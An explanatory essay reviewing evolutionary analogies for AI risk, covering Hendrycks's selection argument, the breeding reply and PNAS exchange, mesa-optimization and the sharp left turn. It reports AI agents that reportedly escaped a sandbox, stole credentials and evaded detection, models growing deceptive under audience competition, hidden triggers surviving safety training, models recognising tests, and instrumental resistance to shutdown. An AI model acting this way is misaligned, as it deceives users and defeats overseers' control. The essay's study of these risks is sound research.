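Natural selection can produce animals that help others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* reviews the usual explanations for such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe give people little protection from AI.

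One explanation is kinship. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as:

r × b > c

Here r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the number of offspring the recipient gains from the help, and c is the number the helper loses by giving it. (Hendrycks's wording reverses the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the standard version.) Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between a person and an AI system r is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough. Two exact copies of a model are as closely related as possible. Kin selection would therefore tend to make AI systems favour one another over people.

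Animals also help those who are likely to return the favour, or help in public and gain a reputation that brings them help later. Hendrycks thinks this will protect people only while they have something to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return. Competition between groups can also reward self-sacrifice within a group, but this would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AI systems outcompeted groups of AI systems alone. Cooperation within a group also may not extend to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but viciously attack others.

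Hendrycks argues against relying on the hope that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral. This would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and AI systems acted on them. He considers it folly to bet on all three. For example, a system maximising total pleasure in the world might conclude that people take up too much space and energy. He puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as carefully designed training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperators band together against those who exploit them.

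All the biological mechanisms on his list explain how organisms that reproduce on their own come to help others. Modern wheat is useful to people without kinship, reciprocity or morality, because farmers choose which seeds to sow.

### Breeding for obedience

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on that kind of control. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI undergoes selection using Lewontin's conditions, which leave open who does the selecting, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody does. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that this difference can be ignored because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population can evolve either way, but they think that what it evolves into depends crucially on whether someone controls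 the selection.

Many dog breeds descend from animals that people chose for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from breeding, so aggression towards people reduces a dog's fitness. This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and it favours the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred some dogs to fight, so the result depends on what the breeder wants.

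Boudry and Friederich also have a narrower idea of selfishness, in which an AI agent is selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. They think it adds nothing to say that the genes of cocker spaniels trick people into copying them by producing cute dogs, because people's fondness for floppy ears already explains why the dogs have them.

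The two sides therefore disagree partly because they mean different things by "selfish". A program that spreads because it keeps people scrolling through videos they later regret watching could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in Boudry and Friederich's, though the effect on its users would be the same under either definition.

Unlike a breeder, a market has no single plan, and competing companies can together produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry by pointing out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition. Airlines depend on passengers' belief that flying is safe. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that rival suppliers would compromise safety, yet it is now one of the safest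 sources of energy per unit produced. In both industries, regulation, liability and public demand made safety profitable.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can do harm in many unrelated ways, some of which nobody has thought of. AI systems are also opaque to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but this did not make the potatoes selfish.

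The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because people can select only for what they notice and care about. Plane crashes are public, and they endanger the passengers who chose the airline. But a customer may never notice that an AI system misled her, and the harm may fall on someone who did not choose the system.

A sufficiently clever agent might work out how people were selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich say this objection is close to circular, since an agent must already be selfish before it has any selfishness to hide. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

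Boudry and Friederich are right that concealment cannot explain where the first selfish agent comes from, but such an agent might arise from something other than selection. For example, according to the instrumental convergence argument, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it has been switched off. They leave that argument outside the scope of their paper. Their reply addresses one way AI could become dangerous, and they warn readers not to conclude that the others have been ruled out.

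Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots in a walled jungle, fighting over a factory where the winners build their offspring. Somebody might set up such a contest deliberately, or release self-copying systems by accident. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI systems redesigning themselves would be an example of blind selection, since the systems would presumably plan the changes.

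### The exchange in PNAS

The argument moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected in *Evolvable AI* that the comparison with domestic animals was too reassuring. Boudry answered in an essay. Quillette published a version in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter in July. The letter called his opponents' view of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". Their reply came out the same month, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?* on his own website.

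Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and that it differs from breeding, but they disagree about how much protection breeding provides.

Part of the disagreement is about how many parties do the selecting. In passages that Boudry quotes from the April paper, Müller and colleagues point out that selection happens at several stages of an AI system's life. The company that builds a system may select for docility. Platforms that adopt it may then favour whatever holds users' attention or gets past content filters, and criminals may favour skill at attacking computers. Later stages could therefore bring back traits that the company had selected against.

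Boudry answers, as he does about open models, that people are still making the choices. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. He adds that AI systems should be less likely to all end up selfish if many different parties do the selecting, just as different owners have bred dogs in different directions.

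Diversity among selectors cancels out selection pressure only on traits where the selectors differ. Suppose there are three equally large groups of users who choose between AI systems partly by how formal they sound, with selection gradients of +0.4, 0 and −0.4. All three groups also tend to keep systems that are hard to replace, with a gradient of +0.1. The pressures on formality average out to zero, but the pressure towards being hard to replace stays at +0.1. It would be useful to know whether most users exert some shared pressure that none of them intends, but neither side has measured this.

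### Whether intelligence erodes control

Müller and colleagues predict that breeding AI systems for intelligence will make them both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They also think an evolving AI system could be dangerous long before it matched human abilities, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

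Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the best now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and colleagues reply that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easily people can control it.

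Chess programs show that ability can grow enormously without producing any wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and nothing it learns about chess would help it get around its owner's restrictions. For an agent that can write code and use the internet, the skills that make it useful are also the skills it would need to get past a restriction.

A reader who commented on Boudry's later essay cited a recent case in which a system of AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. The reader said the agents stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived environments to avoid detection, which amounted to self-preservation in practice.

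The reader thought the system needed no malice to do this, only great skill at pursuing its task. If so, the incident is compatible with Boudry's view of motives, since the behaviour makes sense without an evolved drive to survive or dominate. But the chess comparison is then only partly reassuring, because a system without such a drive could still break through the barriers around it.

### Deception without a stake

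In the April paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers, cues that set off unwanted behaviour, can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry complains that they give no reference for this. He attributes most apparent deception to the models' skill at continuing stories. Language models learn from text by people, who sometimes lie, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI might plausibly say. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive models to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations. He thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models to remove deceptive behaviour when they find it.

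Müller and colleagues answer that the origin of deception matters less than its effect. Whether it evolved or emerged from training, deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Deception would then precede uncontrolled evolution and help cause it.

Boudry responds with a stricter definition of deception, taken from biology, in which deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings does not understand the trick, but the genes for the markings become more common when it works. Boudry argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because whether it deceives anyone does not affect its future copies. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs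 and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal": an evolved animal's lasting drives, which are tied to a sense of self, and a program's narrow target, which applies only in a particular context.

The distinction is useful for forecasting because deception that helps a lineage reproduce should improve from one generation to the next, while a model that is imitating a character in a story may stop deceiving when the story changes. It matters much less to a fraud victim, who loses the same amount of money either way. Boudry himself accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

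Boudry also goes too far in saying that nothing depends on success. Companies train models partly on which answers users prefer, and a popular model is more likely to have successors that resemble it. Flattery and confident falsehoods can spread this way if they please users. This is still a form of breeding, because people do the selecting, but success does affect what gets copied. Boudry's better argument is that companies select against deception, though this holds only for the deception they find.

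### Judging a system by what it does

Müller and colleagues say that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their "phenotypes", or outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. They add that such tests are poor at revealing rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that nearly all breeders worked without such understanding until recently, and that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

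Rare failures are hard to rule out partly because doing so takes so many tests. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no catastrophic failure. Even if the tests perfectly resemble real use, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that answers a million requests a day could still fail catastrophically up to about 300 times a day.

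Dog breeders can also miss rare faults, but the stakes are much smaller. An unexpectedly vicious dog can injure only the people near it, and breeders can watch how its relatives behave before selling many more. A company can release identical copies of a model to millions of people within days, all with the same undetected fault. Some models can also recognise a test and behave well because of it, which dogs don't do. The long history of breeding shows that people can get useful results from organisms they don't understand, but it provides little evidence about how often a very rare fault will go undetected.

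### How close and how bad

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the Chinese city where Covid-19 was first detected. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have been under human control throughout their history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had missed the point. They meant that scientists had known all the conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this, noting that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of a pandemic.

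Even if AI systems did escape and evolve, Boudry does not expect them to wipe out humanity. He points out that computer viruses and the programs that detect them have adapted to each other for decades without a lasting victory for either, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In a footnote he admits an important exception, which is that humans in the late Pleistocene exterminated several species of large animal far less intelligent than themselves. He answers that feral AI systems would also have to compete with well-behaved ones. That requires the well-behaved systems to be at least roughly as capable and to remain under human control, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

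### Winning an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) provides some experimental evidence on how competition for human approval affects a model. Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning in elections and posting on social media. The models wrote rival messages, and another language model, playing members of the public, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the competing models on the winning messages.

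The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they had instructions to remain truthful. In sales, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. These percentages are relative changes, so a very large rise may start from a small base.

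Nobody in the experiment wanted disinformation, and nobody rewarded it directly. The results therefore fit Müller and colleagues' warning that later stages of selection can undo a developer's work. They also fit Boudry's account, because people chose the measure of success and ran the training. As in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, using a measure that left out something important was enough to damage what it omitted. It is less clear whether the audience preferred the falsehoods themselves or vivid, confident writing that happened to contain more of them.

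The experiment is a limited guide to real markets. Its audiences were language models, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people, and it had no regulators, journalists or angry customers to punish a lie after the sale. El and Zou also trained individual models rather than a population that reproduced. They did not find that their models tried to preserve themselves or escape control.

Grant Ramsey and Tao, in the journal *Philosophy of Science* (2026), argue that selfishness is the wrong place to look for the danger from AI evolution. The audience experiment makes that view more plausible. If a model misleads voters because misleading messages win, it does harm without being selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and calling it selfish in Hendrycks's sense adds little to the explanation. Someone who checked only for signs of self-preservation would miss such a model.

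Hendrycks and his critics disagree mainly about his second premise, on competition. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection favours selfishness when nobody chooses the survivors, so they can reject his conclusion only by denying that competition takes that choice away from people. Müller and colleagues think that people who choose by outward behaviour and reward intelligence are already losing control of the selection, though they do not claim that people have lost it. Settling this would require evidence on whether the AI systems people copy most are becoming harder to correct or replace, and whether people copy them because of those traits.

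## Training compared with evolution

A single model could come to pursue the wrong thing even if it had no competitors and nobody copied it. The usual argument for expecting this compares training a model with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people put having descendants above everything else. They like sweet food and sex, which were once linked to having more descendants, and many now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, a developer who trains a model towards one target may get a model that pursues another, and she may not be able to predict which from the target alone.

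In this comparison, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, and a human being corresponds to the trained model. The argument does not depend on whether AI models also evolve as a population.

### Doors and red objects

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced technical terms for the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on some objective. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A trained network might also be one, which they call a mesa-optimizer, if it works by comparing possible plans. Many networks are not optimizers, just as a bottle cap is not, since it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything because its designer has already done the searching.

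A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its developer used in training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors happen to be red. The agent may learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training scores will be the same either way. The developer can tell which it learned only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

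Hubinger and colleagues call this an inner alignment problem, because the reward was right but the agent learned something else from it. An outer alignment problem arises when the reward itself leaves out something the developer cares about, as the prices did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. The analogy with human evolution concerns inner alignment, so examples of badly chosen measures do not directly support it.

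Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. The network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Training supplies P units of "optimization power", roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can do x units of searching for itself costs f(x) of those units, and training has to spread the rest across all N situations. The total for each situation is then:

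(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can supply 1,000 units of optimization, and each unit of search built into a network uses up 10 of them. With 5 situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 units for each, while one that searches as much as possible gets 100. With 20 situations, the figures are 50 and 100, so the network that searches does better. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls several of this model's assumptions questionable, but the model suggests that varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers, which are networks that do their own searching.

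Their paper uses human evolution only as an illustration. They call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. Later writers have relied on it more heavily.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, imagines a company that trains an AI system in many games and simulations. The company teaches it to follow instructions, let people switch it off and answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its obedience does not. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. People reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, but when they became able to reason about genetic fitness,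 they did not start eating in order to increase it.

Soares's explanation is that experience corrects an agent's beliefs much more reliably than its goals. False beliefs make an agent fail at many tasks, whatever its goal, so many kinds of training push it towards accurate thinking. But an agent can think accurately and still have a goal that merely happened to match the developer's during training. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, which would work against any training to accept shutdown.

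Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He does not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he thinks most of the warning signs have already appeared. He could change his mind if the technical understanding of intelligence improved, or if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't yet specify those levels.

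Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the analogy to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Yudkowsky co-founded it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and that this will threaten humanity's survival. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their slogan, "You don't get what you train for." They argue that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail from natural selection, and that a powerful AI system's preferences will be just as hard to predict from its training.

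The AI company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the question, objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not based on evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book "barely justified" its claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them.

### The argument step by step

The analogy is easier to assess as a series of premises:

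1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for their genetic fitness.
2. It produced people who pursue other things, which used to go along with fitness.
3. When people's circumstances changed, those pursuits and fitness came apart in ways that were hard to foresee.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respect caused this.
5. A model trained on one target may therefore pursue another, and nobody may notice until its circumstances or abilities change.

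*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the first premise on the grounds that evolution is not a person and has no goals. But the argument does not depend on evolution having goals, and as a comment on the essay points out, gradient descent has none either. A better objection is that fitness is relative. One lineage can increase its share of the population only if others lose some of theirs, and which traits help depends on the surroundings. Natural selection therefore never had a fixed target like the measure of error a developer might write down.

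People also disagree about how far humans have strayed from fitness. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarises a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that people still want children, have not gone extinct, and may one day have descendants throughout the universe. Byrnes answers that people who really wanted to maximise their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Both points are consistent with the second premise, which is only that people do not pursue fitness for its own sake.

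Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) challenges the third premise. A person born today has learned from modern surroundings since birth, unlike an ancient hunter moved to a city, so Pope treats ancient and modern people as separate training runs. On his account, human history does not show what happens when a developer trains one system and then puts it somewhere new.

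This weakens the analogy, but some people encounter new things as adults. A woman who first tastes ice cream at forty may like it immediately. Pope could reply that her brain keeps learning from rewards, whereas a model with fixed weights does not. Even so, her liking for sweetness evolved before ice cream existed.

### How the two mechanisms differ

| | Human evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
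| What changes | The genome, which guides the growth of a brain | The weights themselves |
| Information in each step | Which individuals left more offspring | An estimate, for every weight, of which direction reduces error |
| What happens to learning | Mostly lost at death, except for what culture passes on | Kept in the weights, and copied with them |
| Who sets the target | Nobody | The developer |
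| Who can inspect and repeat the process | Nobody could while it was happening | The developer can save, test and retrain the model |

Hubinger and colleagues point out that natural selection shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA. They think this may favour compact, general methods, such as searching for a good plan, over long lists of fixed responses. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so it lacks that pressure. This makes human evolution a less reliable guide to whether training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for good plans.

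One speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, accepts that the mechanisms of evolution and training differ but thinks the lesson is the same, because human motives don't include the concept of fitness. According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, evolution could not have made ancestral humans value genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model encounters human values throughout its training.

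*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a more recent reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness. The essay acknowledges, however, that a model may understand its developer's intentions without following them. For instance, a model trained to be helpful may confirm a distressed user's delusions because its training also rewarded it for being pleasant to talk to.

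### Why blind mutations can follow a gradient

Gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, while mutations are random. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the two methods can, on average, change the weights in the same way. In their simplest procedure, a program adds a small random number to each weight in a network. It keeps the changed network if the error is no higher than before. Otherwise, it restores the original and tries again.

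A short argument gives the result. Let U be the error and g its gradient, which points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. Let z be how far a mutation moves the weights in that direction. If the mutation is small enough, the rest of it has almost no effect on the error, so:

ΔU ≈ |g| × z

Before selection, z is as likely to be negative as positive. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the typical size of the change to each weight. The program keeps a mutation only if z is zero or negative. If rejected mutations count as no movement, the average movement along g is:

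∫ z p(z) dz, taken from −∞ to 0, = −σ / √(2π) ≈ −0.4σ

Here p(z) is the probability density of z. Sideways movements cancel out, because the program is as likely to keep a step in one direction as a step in the opposite direction. The average change in the weights is therefore:

average Δx = −(σ / √(2π)) × g / |g|

Under a rule that rejects all harmful mutations, the average step points straight down the gradient and has the same length however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also analyse a rule that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, but less often the more harmful they are. On average, that rule gives ordinary gradient descent, with longer steps on steeper slopes.

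They checked the result by training a network with 7,489 weights and biases to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 separate runs with random mutations was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, and it breaks down when the mutations are too large.

The average also hides an enormous difference in the amount of computation needed. On a constant slope, the formulas imply that each trial moves the network about 0.4σ downhill on average, but also adds random movement of about σ√(N/2), where N is the number of weights. Downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random movement grows only with the square root of that number. The downhill movement therefore takes about πN trials to equal the random movement, or about three trillion trials for a network with a trillion weights.

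Jacob Buckman similarly argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that in evolution generally, under certain assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, and that gradient descent is just a far more efficient way to calculate it. The assumptions matter because, by Lande's formula, a population whose traits vary together can evolve in a different direction from the selection gradient.

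These results answer the objection that the analogy fails because mutations are random and gradients are not. But Whitelam and colleagues mutated the weights of a single network against a fixed measure of error, whereas human evolution changed genomes, which build brains that then learn for themselves. Their proof also does not show whether a network's goals are the intended ones, because two methods that produce the same network produce the same goals, whether good or bad.

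### Why human abilities took off

Pope argues that the human leap in ability came from a gap between slow genetic change and fast learning. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass much more of their learning on through culture. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

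Pope argues that AI training has no such gap, because developers use most of their computing power for one large training run and keep what the model learns. To repeat the human leap, they would have to build a learner whose own training signal left out human aims, give it billions of times more learning than went into creating it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car company that used landmines as hubcaps, since other carmakers would learn nothing from its exploding cars.

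He does not rule out very fast progress, because AI systems might speed up AI research or collect new data to train themselves on. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and easier to prepare for because researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope sets too strict a standard. If people could never learn from a past case whose mechanism differed from AI's, they would have to discard almost every historical comparison. According to a reply in the discussion of that response, the car company example was meant to show that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes. This principle is sound, and close to Hesse's point about vertical relations in an analogy, but it rules out the sharp left turn only if Pope has found the only mechanism that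 could cause one.

Byrnes thinks he has not. People also judge which of the ideas they pass on make sense, and build on the ones they keep. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In early 2025 Byrnes thought the AI models then available could not do this to any significant degree, but he expected later ones to. Such a system could keep discovering options its developers had never considered. Since this process would continue indefinitely, it would not depend on a one-time change from genetic to cultural learning.

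Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a fictional alternative. A designer called Ev gives the first humans drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tests the humans in Africa and leaves. When she returns 100,000 years later, she is surprised to find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress hunger, even though she chose every drive herself.

Ev left people alone for all that time, whereas AI developers can keep watching and correcting their systems, and Byrnes accepts that this is an important difference. He also sets out an optimistic view that he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. On this view, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who could not make a super-plague can still object to one, for example, so a model could learn human preferences about things nobody yet knows how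 to do. Byrnes doubts that those preferences would hold up as the model kept finding new options and new ways of thinking.

Pope's objection is strongest against the claim that AI abilities will increase suddenly because human abilities did. It is weaker against the inner alignment problem, which can arise without a sudden increase. The agent in the maze would go to the wrong place the first time it met a blue door, even if its abilities had grown slowly.

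### A possibility, a probability or a forecast

Human evolution is only one case, but it is enough to show that selecting for one thing can produce capable agents that pursue others. The maze example shows this too, without relying on biology. Researchers can now also study trained models directly. They have found, for example, that training a model on a narrow task can cause it to misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment.

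A single case is very weak evidence of how likely this is. Soares calls human evolution "the one real example" of developing intelligence, but an early commenter on his essay asked whether raising a child should count as well. The comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise compares AI training with how people learn values during their lives, rather than with evolution. Brains and AI models both learn by prediction and reward, and from a great deal of language. Most children do not grow up to be dangerous, but their reward systems come from a long evolutionary history that AI models do not share.

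*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* prefers a comparison with dog breeding, as Boudry and Friederich do, because AI developers, like breeders, choose what to reward and in what surroundings. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with better owners, and that no analogy can replace the study of gradient descent. Its claim that developers have "complete control" over what they select for goes too far, because choosing the reward does not settle what a model learns from it, as the red doors example shows.

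The analogy is least useful for predicting which goals a model will have. Humans evolved to like sweetness and sex because both used to correlate with fitness. Someone who knew how early humans lived could have guessed that they would like sweet things, but probably not that their descendants would invent sucralose. Similarly, one could guess that a model will pursue something that correlated with reward in training, which narrows the possibilities but still leaves many.

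Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of catastrophe therefore needs support from other arguments. They would have to show that very different goals lead to similar dangerous behaviour, as the instrumental convergence argument claims, and that developers will fail to find and correct the wrong goals. The analogy is a good reason for regulators to require tests in which a model pursuing the intended goal would behave differently from one pursuing a likely substitute, such as a maze with blue doors, but it can't be used to predict how many models will fail them.

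## Models compared with organisms, species and symbionts

Some researchers think a finished AI model has more in common with a living thing than with a machine. They say that developers grow models instead of building them, or that scientists should study models as they study animals. Others call AI a new species, or expect people and AI to merge into a single organism. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

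### Grown, not built

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributes the phrase to his co-founder Chris Olah, who leads a team that studies what happens inside models. In an early interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah asked people to imagine an alien organism that landed on Earth and could do things nobody knew how to program a computer to do. He gave a more detailed version in late 2024, in an interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He called a network's architecture a scaffold and the training objective a light. Developers make both, he said, and an "almost biological entity or organism" grows up the scaffold towards the light.

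Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, took up the phrase in 2025 and compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, who has mixed feelings about the phrase, points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that it then appeared in discussions of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A similar phrase appeared in May 2026 in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which describes modern systems as "more 'cultivated' than 'built'", according to Commonweal. At the encyclical's presentation, Olah said that engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, and that AI models are not like that (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*).

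Nobody writes a model's weights, and this is the sound part of the comparison. Trott separates two things that people therefore don't know. One is why training a model to predict text gives it other abilities, such as apparently keeping track of what a character in a story knows. The other is how the weights produce any particular behaviour, even when their values are public. He imagines people training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it has learned to drive. They can see every cog but don't know which ones steer it.

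The comparison goes too far when it suggests that nobody chose anything. Amodei compares a gardener's choices, such as the species, water and trellis, with a developer's choices of architecture, broad type of data and training algorithm. This list is incomplete for a commercial model, whose developers also choose which answers to reward in post-training, which tests the model must pass and which tools it can use. A model can flatter its users because trainers chose to reward pleasant answers, even though nobody wrote the flattery into its weights.

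Calling a model "grown" can also imply claims that nobody has argued for. A reader of Trott's essay commented that borrowing the idea of growth from nature means also accepting complexity and emergence, and that complex things are inherently "indeterministic". But a developer can repeat a small training run exactly by using the same data, software and starting values, which is not possible when growing a plant. Large runs usually differ slightly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which many chips add up their results. Trott prefers to say directly what engineers do and don't know about a model. This is less memorable but more useful to an official, because it separates the questions a developer should be able to answer from those that need research.

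Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* disagrees, because steam engines worked long before thermodynamics explained them. Amodei's claim is stronger when applied to the parts, since a steam engineer knew what each valve was for even without a good theory of heat. Domesticated plants and animals, which people bred for thousands of years without knowing genetics, are a better precedent if they count as technology. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, defines technology as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves.

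Commonweal takes the pope's word "cultivated" to imply that developers have more responsibility, because the outcome is less predictable. That seems right, since a grower who cannot tell whether a new variety of potato will be poisonous has more reason to test it before selling it.

### Studying models as biologists study organisms

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, then realised that he and his colleagues were "studying behavior in a new ecosystem". He gathered 22 co-authors from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology (Quanta Magazine, *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) argued that the study of AI systems should draw on the other sciences as well as computer science.

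They took their questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who thought that a full account of an animal's behaviour needs four kinds of answer. Here are his questions applied to birdsong and to an imaginary chatbot that flatters its users:

| Question | Birdsong | A flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerves and muscles produce the song? | Which parts of the network make a flattering answer more likely? |
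| Development | Does a young bird learn the song from older birds? | Which data and rewards taught the model to flatter? |
| Function | Does singing help a male find a mate? | Do flattering models keep more customers? |
| Evolutionary history | How did the bird's ancestors sing? | Did an earlier model pass on the habit through its weights, data or methods? |

A chatbot does not have to be alive for these questions to apply. In *Concept 1*, Rahwan's centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development uses them "despite fundamental differences between machines and biological organisms". They are useful because answering one does not answer another. A developer may know exactly which reward led to the flattery without knowing how the network produces it.

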